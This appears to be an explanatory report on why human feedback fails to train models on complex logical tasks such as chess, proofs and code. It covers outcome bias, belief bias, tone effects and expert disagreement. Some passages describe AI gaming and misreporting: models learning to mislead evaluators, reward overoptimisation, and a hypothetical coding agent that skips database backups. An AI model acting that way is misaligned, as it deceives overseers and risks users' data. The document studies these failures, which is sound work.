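# Limits of Human Feedback for Training Decision Models on Complex Logical Tasks

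## Decision models, complex logical tasks and learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. Usually, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. A model learns to predict these choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system until its outputs score well with that model. Most people first saw the results in ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in 2022, but the method is some years older, and researchers have also applied it to game-playing programs and simulated robots. All these uses rely on the assumption that people can tell better outputs from worse ones. This assumption is least reliable when the quality of an output depends on a long chain of reasoning.

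A *decision model* is a trained system that maps a situation to an action or an answer, such as a game player, planner, prover or coding agent. A *complex logical task* is one where rules or inference determine how good an answer is, but working that out takes many dependent steps. In chess, the model maps a position to a move. The rules alone determine whether a move keeps a won game won, but a player may have to follow a dozen replies, and the answers to each, to see that a quiet knight retreat does so. In mathematics, the model maps a statement to a proof, and one bad inference on the third page ruins the whole proof. A program must meet its specification on every input, and it may fail on one that nobody thought to test.

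### Decision, result and justification

Suppose a chess player gives up a rook for an attack. The opponent overlooks the refutation and loses, and the winner then writes a persuasive note about the weakness of the opponent's king. A person judging this play could be judging the decision, the result or the justification. The decision is the choice of move, given the position and what the player could work out from it, and here it was bad. The result was a win. The justification is the written note, which may be unsound and may have little to do with how the player chose the move. Similarly, a program can pass its tests by luck while its comments describe an algorithm the code does not implement. In a proof, the argument is both the answer and the justification.

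People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In the five studies in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), undergraduates read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles and their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, so the outcome was no guide to the quality of the thinking. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 online participants instead of the original 20, found an effect in the same direction. Designers who want feedback on the decisions themselves therefore have to hide the outcomes from evaluators or accept that the ratings will partly reflect luck.

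### The training loop

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. Developers usually repeat these steps. The *policy* is the decision model seen as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives output $y$ in situation $x$.

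The loop starts from an existing policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a language model, this is usually a network trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. The developer draws a situation $x$ from a collection $\rho$ and has the policy produce two outputs, $y$ and $y'$. An *evaluator*, a person who judges a model's outputs for training or testing, then gives a *verdict* $v$. A verdict can be a score or a right-or-wrong mark, but the standard kind is a *comparison*, which records only which output the evaluator thinks is better.

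After $n$ verdicts the developer fits a *reward model* $\hat r$, a network that takes a situation and an output and returns one number, its prediction of how an evaluator would score that output. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat r_\phi(x_i,y_i),\;\hat r_\phi(x_i,y'_i),\;v_i\big)+\lambda(\phi).$$

Here $\ell$ is a loss that is large when the two scores disagree with verdict $i$ and small when they agree, and $\lambda$ penalizes parameters that fit the collected verdicts too closely to be useful on new ones. For comparisons, the loss usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that an evaluator prefers one output to the other.

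With the reward model in place, the developer trains the policy against it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which in the present symbols is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

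The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over situations from $\rho$ and the policy's outputs in them, so the term before the minus sign is the average score the policy earns from the reward model. The term after it is the *KL penalty*. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the new policy and the starting policy agree and grows as they diverge, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is most trustworthy near the outputs that evaluators saw. A policy allowed to move far from those outputs tends to produce outputs that score high for bad reasons, a failure known as overoptimisation.

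The exact solution to this objective is a policy that, in each situation $x$, gives output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$. This expression is the output's starting probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its score, and rises steeply when $\beta$ is small. Real training only approximates this solution, through many small updates with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation. The developer then samples outputs from the new policy, collects verdicts on them, and repeats the process.

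### Recognising without demonstrating

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a formula for the reward, and for many goals nobody can write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings may capture the goal roughly, but training will then often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without achieving the goal. Learning from demonstrations avoids the need for a formula, but it fails where no person can perform the task, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) adds that a model trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, whereas people can give feedback on a task without being nearly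 optimal at it themselves.

Checking a solution to a logical task is often easier than finding one, but how much easier depends on the task. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, and most proofs are easier to follow than to invent. But judging a quiet chess move takes much the same calculation as choosing it, so an evaluator who could not have found the move may also struggle to recognise that it is good.

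Christiano and colleagues turned the argument into a working method for deep neural networks. Their agents acted in simulated environments while people compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. A reward model learned from the comparisons as they came in. The agents started from random behaviour, and the objective did not penalise them for moving away from a starting policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the formal use of KL distances in RLHF to work on language models in 2019.

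The people who compared the clips were mostly contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm. They gave 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. An average comparison took three to five seconds, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. On the robotics tasks, the method nearly matched training on the true reward, although on some tasks human comparisons were only half as efficient as artificial ones computed from that reward. The Atari results were more mixed. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human feedback beat training the same algorithm on the true reward, because the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under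 an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward formula.

Repeating the loop throughout training mattered. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

The contractors were instructed to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to count only what they saw in it. They were therefore judging results that were visible within two seconds, which is very different from judging a chess sacrifice whose value becomes clear twenty moves later. The 2017 experiments are good evidence that people can define a goal by recognising it, but almost no evidence that people can recognise the quality of a long inference.

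### Three rewards

What evaluators approve is one quantity and how good an output is another, and the training objective contains neither of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep three rewards apart:

- $R^*$ is *true quality*: how good an output is by the standard the task sets, whatever evaluators think of it.
- $R^{\text{human}}$ is what evaluators approve, and in practice these are usually individuals with limited time.
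- $R^{\text{train}}$ is what the reward model predicts, a cheap stand-in for $R^{\text{human}}$ and the only one of the three that training pushes upwards. It is the $\hat r$ of the objective.

On a common scale, the error in the training signal splits into two parts:

$$R^{\text{train}}-R^* \;=\; \big(R^{\text{train}}-R^{\text{human}}\big)+\big(R^{\text{human}}-R^*\big).$$

More verdicts or a larger network can reduce the imitation error, which is the difference between $R^{\text{train}}$ and $R^{\text{human}}$. But even a reward model that imitates its evaluators perfectly still has all of their judgement error, which is the difference between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$.

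One of Wen and colleagues' set-ups shows how easy it is to miss the second kind of error. They found that people who checked programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. To imitate this, they set $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest of a problem's unit tests, while $R^*$ required it to pass all of them, 34 on average. $R^{\text{train}}$ correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). It was a good reward model by the usual measure, agreement with people, partly because it missed the same kinds of errors they did.

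### One puzzle through the pipeline

A puzzle in teaching material from the University of Toronto is small enough to follow through the whole feedback loop. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is single. Is a married person looking at a single person? The answer is yes. If Anne is single, then married Jack is looking at her, and if she is married, then she is looking at single George. It is tempting to reply that one cannot tell, because Anne's marital status is not given.

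Carroll writes in *Are You a Cognitive Miser?* that over 80 percent of people choose "cannot be determined." The *Guardian* put a similar question to its readers in 2016, and 72 percent of some 200,000 respondents got it wrong, according to Mental Floss' *This 'Marriage' Logic Puzzle Stumps Over 70 Percent of People*.

Suppose a language model answers "yes" half the time and "cannot be determined" the other half, each time with a sentence of justification. Suppose also that evaluators prefer "cannot be determined" in 72 percent of comparisons, matching the share of *Guardian* readers who got the answer wrong. This figure is probably too high, since a person who sees the two cases spelled out may well change their mind. The reward model that best fits these comparisons reproduces the evaluators' preferences exactly, so it scores the wrong answer $\ln(0.72/0.28)\approx 0.94$ higher than the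 right one.

The exact solution of the training objective gives the model's share of wrong answers after training. With $\beta=1$, the share rises from 50 to 72 percent, which matches the evaluators' error rate. With $\beta=0.5$ it rises to 87 percent, and with $\beta=0.2$ to 99 percent, so the model almost always gives the wrong answer that only a majority of evaluators preferred.

| Answer | True quality | Comparisons won | Reward-model score | Probability before training | Probability after training, β = 0.5 |
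|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 28% | 0 | 50% | 13% |
| Cannot be determined | 0 | 72% | 0.94 | 50% | 87% |

Another round would not obviously help. Two independent samples from the original policy include one right and one wrong answer half the time, but after training with $\beta=0.5$ that falls to about 23 percent. Evaluators would then have fewer chances to favour the right answer, even if they had since learned to recognise it.

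Scoring against an answer key would have reversed the outcome, because "yes" would score 1 and "cannot be determined" would score 0. But "yes, because Anne is married" would also score 1, even though it relies on an assumption the puzzle does not justify. A human or automated grader would have to read the justification to catch this error.

### RLHF beside automatic checks in 2026

When a task comes with such a key, developers now mostly train on it. A *verifiable reward* is computed by an automatic check, such as a unit test, an answer key or a proof checker. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes RLHF as one piece of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's general training on text. Post-training relies on verifiable rewards in domains like mathematics and code, and uses RLHF mainly to shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. *What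 Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, advises developers to make a task verifiable if possible, and to use learned reward models where no program can check correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a growing practice that falls between the two, in which a language model marks each answer to an open-ended task against a written list of criteria.

A single system can also combine the methods. According to Lambert, the last training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 mixed verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Liu and colleagues call verifiable rewards a complement to RLHF, not a replacement, because even where a check exists, it usually captures a narrow notion of quality. In complex logical tasks, people therefore still have to judge what the check leaves out, such as whether another programmer could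 maintain a correct program, or whether the specification described the right task.

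## Why people misjudge decisions in complex logical tasks

RLHF assumes that people can recognise a good output even when they could not have produced it. This holds for some tasks because people can verify a correct answer with a short check. Other tasks have no such check, so evaluators search only some of the possibilities and rely on cues such as the outcome, the conclusion and the tone.

### When judging is easier than doing

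To check a completed sudoku, a person only has to confirm that each of its 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) contains every digit from 1 to 9, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Factoring is similar. A person looking for a factor of 8,051 by trying the primes in order has to try 23 of them to find 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

Computer scientists call the filled grid or the pair of factors a *certificate*: extra information that makes a claim easy to confirm. They define the complexity class NP as the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate. In symbols, a problem whose "yes" cases form the set $L$ is in NP if there are a checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $p$ such that

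$$x\in L \iff \text{some } c \text{ with } |c|\le p(|x|) \text{ gives } V(x,c)=1,$$

where the running time of $V$ grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$. The definition promises nothing about "no" answers. A filled grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but for puzzles of arbitrary size nobody knows a short certificate that it has only one.

To prove that a chess move wins by force, a player must show an answer to every possible reply, then to every reply that follows, and so on until mate. If the opponent has 30 legal replies each time, a mate in three involves 30² = 900 lines of play, and a mate in seven involves 30⁶, or 729 million. Checks and captures leave the opponent fewer sensible replies, so a person can often verify a series of them but not a quiet retreat. Verifying that a move is the *best* one is harder still, because the judge must also compare it with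 every alternative.

Checking a proof would be routine if mathematicians wrote out every step, but they skip some, and the reader must decide whether a missing step is obvious or is where the argument fails. People are bad at noticing what is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and say whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0 percent of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 percent of the explanations with no planted error, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Moral reasoning is very different from mathematics, and some participants may have thought the missing step too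 obvious to state, but readers of proofs can make the same assumption.

Evaluators have even less to check when a plan's effects come late. They can either predict those effects, which is most of the planner's own work, or wait for the results, which depend partly on luck.

### Judging by a shallow search

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines how people judge games without calculating every line of play. In the study, 238 people judged two-player board games that almost none of them had encountered before. Most of the 121 games were variations on noughts and crosses. In one, a player needed four in a row on a ten-by-ten board; in another, the first player to complete a line lost; and in a third, the second player opened with two pieces.

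An earlier paper on the work, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, describes the procedure. Each person judged ten of the games, plus ordinary noughts and crosses, from the rules alone. An on-screen board let them try out moves. On scales from 0 to 100 they estimated the chance $q$ of a draw and the chance $w$ that the first player would win if there was no draw, assuming that both sides played reasonably. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's expected payoff is

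$$(1-q)(2w-1).$$

If someone thought a draw had a 20 percent chance, and that the first player had a 70 percent chance of winning if there was no draw, they were estimating a payoff of 0.32.

The researchers compared these judgements with those of several computer players. Their own model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. In the 2024 version, the value of placing a piece on square $p$ in position $s$ is

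$$V(p,s)=2^{\,1-c}+2^{\,a}+2^{\,b}.$$

Here $c$ is the distance from the centre of the board, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $a$ is the length of the longest line the move gives the player, counting only lines that can still become winning lines, and $b$ is the length of the longest opposing line the move blocks, minus one half. A move that wins immediately or prevents an immediate loss gets a bonus. The model picks each move with probability proportional to $e^{V}$. To evaluate a whole game, it plays the game against itself a few times and averages the results.

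In the 2025 paper, a model using this simple procedure accounted for 81 percent of the variation between games in people's average payoff judgements. One half of the participants predicted the other half about equally well (82 percent), so there was almost no variation left to explain. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65 percent, and one that moved at random accounted for 47 percent. The model best matched the spread of people's answers when it simulated five to seven games before answering.

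Good players of these games look for a fork, a move that creates two threats when the opponent can block only one. In the formula, $a$ measures only the longest line, so a fork scores no higher than a single threat of the same length. If the model describes people's judgements correctly, they will all undervalue forks, so asking more people will not correct the error.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, could estimate the result of perfect play for 78 of the games. People's payoff judgements came within 0.5 of that estimate in 69 percent of these games, compared with 57 percent for the random player, 88 percent for the language model GPT-5 and 92 percent for the five-move searcher.

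Counting the remaining 31 percent as mistakes would be unfair, because the question was about reasonable play, not perfect play. Two novices may well split a series of games that an expert moving first would always win. Collins and colleagues had 302 other people play 40 of the games for the first time. The earlier participants' estimates predicted the results about as well as the Intuitive Gamer model, which explained 72 percent of the variation. People were reasonably good at forecasting how people like themselves would play. But someone evaluating a decision model has to judge how good a move is against the strongest reply, and simulating how novices would play is a poor guide to that.

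The study tested novices who thought about each game for about a minute, and it leaves open whether the same account would work for chess or Go. People search further when they can. Late in the games, when few legal moves remained, models with deeper search fitted the players' choices about as well as the Intuitive Gamer. Experts also look further ahead than beginners. But each extra move of depth multiplies the number of lines of play, so skill lets a person judge more positions but nowhere near all of those in the game.

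### Knowing how it turned out

An evaluator who cannot work through a decision's consequences can look at its outcome instead. In Baron and Hershey's study, outcomes swayed students' judgments of decisions even though the students knew everything the decision maker knew. If they had known less than the decision maker, it would have been reasonable to learn something from the outcome.

Suppose that sound decisions succeed 70 percent of the time and unsound ones 50 percent, and that an evaluator considers a particular decision equally likely to be either. The result should then change the probability that the decision was sound only modestly, from 50 percent to about 58 percent after a success or 38 percent after a failure. An evaluator who has already checked the reasoning and found it sound should not change that judgment at all, because whether a sound decision succeeds is a matter of luck.

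Over many verdicts, much of this luck cancels out. If evaluators always prefer the decision that succeeded, the unsound decision will win 30 percent of the comparisons in which only one of the two succeeds, so the majority will still favour the sound one. The bias does lasting damage when a bad decision usually ends well. For example, a coding agent might skip a backup before changing a database. This saves an hour in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 1,000 hours in the other, an average loss of about nine hours per run. Evaluators who judge single runs by their results will prefer this agent to a careful one 99 times in 100, and collecting more comparisons will only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

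### Believing the conclusion

People also judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call *belief bias*. The classic demonstration is *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), in which students judged whether the conclusions of short two-premise arguments had to follow. Both the valid and the invalid arguments included some with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones.

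One argument ran: no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, so some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The conclusion sounds odd, but the argument is valid. Another ran: no addictive things are inexpensive, and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it does not follow, since the premises allow every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette. Over three experiments, the students accepted these shares of the conclusions:

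| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The students paid some attention to logic, since validity raised acceptance by an average of 32 percentage points, but believability raised it by 47. Believability also had a larger effect on invalid arguments (61 points) than on valid ones (33 points). One explanation is that people accept a conclusion they already believe without checking the argument, and look for flaws only when they dislike the conclusion.

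Belief bias causes two problems for RLHF. A model can earn approval for a bad argument by attaching it to a conclusion the evaluator expects, and the 71 percent in the table is the false positive rate for such arguments. Evaluators also reject sound arguments for surprising conclusions nearly half the time, which penalises the unexpected findings that people want from a strong prover or planner.

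Park and colleagues found that participants who agreed more with the final judgement in an AI-written explanation were less likely to report an error in its reasoning, with a correlation of −0.29. Among participants who read a flawed explanation, those who missed the flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7, compared with 3.30 for those who reported one. These figures do not show that agreement makes people careless, because the researchers did not control who noticed an error, and noticing one may lower agreement.

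### Confident wording and other surface cues

Checking a claim takes effort and hearing its tone takes none. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what this does to evaluators. They took five language models of the time and asked them to summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative in some cases and cautious in others. Crowdworkers, who did not see those instructions, then marked each output for factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out the cases where a model refused to answer, they found these error rates:

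| Hidden instruction on tone | Outputs crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Outputs researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The researchers judged the authoritative outputs wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked them wrong less than a third as often. The cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims, which partly explains why they were wrong less often. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect, since they had designed the experiment and checked only 300 examples for each type of error.

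The crowdworkers had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs against a list of error types, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent under three minutes on each pair. They therefore probably missed many errors for lack of time. Lack of time does not explain why tone changes which errors people miss, except that people in a hurry need something other than careful checking to base a verdict on.

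Evaluators' general impressions of a response also affected their ratings of specific properties. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different request. Evaluators rightly rated these responses as less relevant, but they also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither property depends on the request. A second group, which gave overall scores instead of looking for errors, scored assertive responses higher, with a correlation of 0.68 between overall score and rated assertiveness. This does not prove that tone caused the higher scores, because better answers may also sound more assertive. But a reward model trained on such scores cannot separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

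The earlier study used 2023 models on everyday writing tasks. The experiment by Park and colleagues used newer models and changed only words of certainty, such as "might" or "definitely", in otherwise identical explanations. Participants reported an error in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. These averages appear to include explanations with no planted error, so some of the drop may reflect a general reluctance to object to a confident speaker. Participants' agreement and trust barely changed with tone. The effect was smaller than in the earlier study but in the same direction, and neither study covered logic or mathematics.

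*Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and language models to rate comments, some of which contained a logical fallacy. Labels attributed the comments to a person, an AI system or both, and these labels biased people's judgements more than the models'. The presence of a fallacy also affected people's ratings much more than their confidence in those ratings. A developer who discarded the verdicts people were unsure of would therefore probably keep many of the mistakes.

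### What experts miss

The answer keys of difficult AI tests give some evidence of whether specialists with time to think avoid most of these errors, because each entry records an expert's judgement of the right answer. The most closely examined of these tests is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected from nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Every question came with an answer and a worked solution. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the field gave feedback on each question before organisers or trained experts approved it.

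FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research tools, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29 percent of the answers to be wrong or misleading in light of published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. Phan and colleagues later put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4 percent for the whole public set and about 18 percent for biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore depends on how many experts must object before an answer counts as doubtful.

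Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough revision so far in *HLE-Verified*. They combined outside experts, repeated attempts by several AI models and a final decision by their own specialists. They passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all the revised questions had wrong answers, since some revisions concerned only the formatting or the worked solution. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, more than 92 percent of the problem statements were sound, but 36.8 percent of the answers and 65.9 percent of the worked solutions were wrong. Reviewers had therefore approved many questions with a correct answer but a faulty solution.

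One of the corrected questions shows how an expert can slip. It concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes each next word and a target model accepts it with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right).$$

The question was how often the target accepts when the two models are identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines round numbers slightly differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are equal. The first answer can be true on a real machine, so the correction depends on how the question is interpreted.

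Models did far better after Zhai and colleagues corrected the questions and answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the revised items rose from 14 to 52 percent. Much of the model's apparent failure was due to errors in the answer key. The size of the gain calls for some caution, because the auditors found suspicious items partly by looking for disagreement between models and the key, which made models likely to benefit from the corrections.

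The way questions were selected can inflate these error rates, so they do not show that specialists get one answer in six wrong in their ordinary work. The organisers accepted a question only if leading AI models failed to answer it, and a correct model answer counts as a failure when the answer key is wrong. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 (19 percent) passed this filter. If 3 percent of all submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16 percent of the questions that remained. The same thing can happen whenever developers select cases where a model and its human evaluators disagree. As the model improves, the evaluators' mistakes make up a growing share of those cases.

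The audits show that longer reviews by more experts find errors that a short review missed, but for now they still leave some questions unresolved. After all their checks, Zhai and colleagues could not settle 28 percent of the questions, because the experts disagreed, the answer depended on unstated assumptions, or the subject was outside their specialists' knowledge.

### A fundamental limit, or a task for smaller pieces?

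Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF, though they say the distinction is not strict. They class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, since better working conditions and quality checks can reduce them. They class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental. They argue that because human cognitive capacity is limited, people will be unable to judge some outputs well even with full information and plenty of time. As evidence they cite, among other work, a critique study in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in summaries.

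Crowdworkers with three minutes to compare a pair of outputs, and reviewers with a few minutes for a research-level question, are examples of the tractable problem. A quiet chess move that takes millions of lines to verify is an example of the fundamental one. The biases are harder to classify. Casper and colleagues mention cognitive biases under careless mistakes, but the students who accepted the cigarette argument had only two short premises to think about, so neither a lack of capacity nor a heavy workload explains their error well. The best remedy for this kind of bias is often to hide the cue that triggers it. Developers can conceal outcomes, rewrite outputs in a uniform tone and remove names. Belief bias is harder to remove this way because the cue is the conclusion itself, and nobody can judge a proof without knowing what it is supposed to prove.

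One reply to the claim of a fundamental limit is that people can break a hard task into parts that are each easy to check, as a company does when it audits its accounts. This works only if a person can judge each part without mastering the rest, there are few enough parts to get through, and the whole is sure to be correct when all the parts are.

A fully written-out proof comes close to meeting these conditions, although small error rates add up over its length. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and an evaluator wrongly objects to 1 percent of sound steps. A perfect proof then has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, chance of being accepted. If a step fails only when two evaluators both object, and their errors are independent, that chance rises to 98 percent. However, this rule also lets more flawed steps through. If each evaluator catches 90 percent of them, the pair rejects only 81 percent. And if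 the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes, the second one adds little.

Chess fails the condition on the number of parts. Each line of play may be easy to follow, but there are far too many to check, and choosing which ones to examine takes skill the evaluator lacks. Plans often fail the condition that sound parts make a sound whole. For example, two changes to a program can each pass review but halt the program when they run together, because each waits for the other to finish.

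Splitting an output into parts that people check separately therefore works for some tasks and not others. Even where it works, it partly supports the claim by Casper and colleagues that overcoming the limit would mean no longer using human feedback the way RLHF does, since checking hundreds of separate claims is already fairly different from asking a person which of two answers is better. Someone must also confirm that the list of parts is complete, which requires judging the whole task and looking for missing steps, the kind of error that Park and colleagues found people least likely to notice.

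## How experience, preference and intuition make evaluators differ

People share many of the biases that lead them to misjudge logical tasks, but two competent evaluators can give opposite verdicts on the same proof or program. One may recognise a kind of flaw that the other has never seen, or have a better-trained intuition for where to look. They may also want different things, in which case neither has made a mistake. A developer needs to know why they disagree, because averaging verdicts to cancel out mistakes also hides real differences in what people want.

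### What experienced readers look for

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they judged whether six short proofs were valid. Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, which the mathematicians caught reliably and the students did not. One of these relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55 percent of the students did, little better than chance.

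Students and mathematicians took about the same time overall, but students spent 55 percent of it looking at the formulas and mathematicians 45 percent. The mathematicians' eyes also moved between lines nearly 50 percent more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think they were searching for the unstated reason that connects one line to the next. In the proof about remainders, the mathematicians looked back most at steps that needed such a reason. However, six of the proof's eight steps needed one, so this may partly reflect a habit of looking back everywhere. If the explanation is right, training teaches people to look for missing steps, the kind of flaw that untrained readers are most likely to overlook.

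Experience helped only with the clear mistakes. On the other three proofs, whose validity is debatable, the two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly, and the mathematicians disagreed among themselves. They split six to six on one proof, and five of the 12 rejected another, a short number theory proof that two other researchers had labelled "the real thing" because they thought it obviously valid.

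### Where experts draw the line

A larger study shows what such a split can be about. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, gave 109 research mathematicians a short argument for a basic fact of calculus, $\int x^{-1}\,dx=\ln x+c$. At one point the argument swaps the order of two operations, taking a limit and integrating. This is not always safe. Let $f_n$ be the function that equals $n$ between 0 and $1/n$ and equals 0 everywhere else. The area under it is always 1, but at any fixed point its value becomes 0 once $n$ is large enough, so the order changes the answer:

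$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\int_0^1 f_n(x)\,dx=1,\qquad \int_0^1\lim_{n\to\infty}f_n(x)\,dx=0.$$

In the calculus argument the swap happens to be legitimate, but nothing in the text explained why.

Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos report in *How mathematicians obtain conviction* that 29 of the 109 mathematicians accepted the argument and 80 rejected it. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17 percent of the pure mathematicians. The researchers then told everyone that a colleague had objected to the swap. More than 80 percent called the objection reasonable, but 24 of the 29 who had accepted the argument said the objection did not make it invalid. These 24 disagreed with their colleagues about how much a proof may leave out. A rule about what a proof must include could settle that disagreement, but more time to evaluate the argument would not.

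Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity. Giaquinto (2016), in a talk titled *Mathematical proof*, replied that the data do not rule out an objective standard. Disagreement alone cannot rule one out, since one side may be wrong. A later study suggests that the calculus argument was unusually divisive. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found a strong consensus that the typical ones were valid proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

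Mathematicians agree less about how good a proof is than about whether a typical proof is valid. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, an exploratory study, four professors' marks for the same proof often differed by three or more points out of ten. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to rate one proof's aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility, and found widespread disagreement on all four. By contrast, when Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same result, the mathematicians agreed very closely about which ones explained it better. Comparing proofs plausibly produces more agreement than rating them, because two people can rank proofs in the same order even if one marks more harshly. These studies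 do not prove this, however, because they measured different qualities.

The nine mathematicians interviewed for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or an undergraduate had written them. A reader may assume that a colleague skipped a step because it was easy, but that a student skipped it because it was hard. Evaluators reading a language model's proof may differ over which assumption to make unless their instructions specify one.

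### When intuition deserves trust

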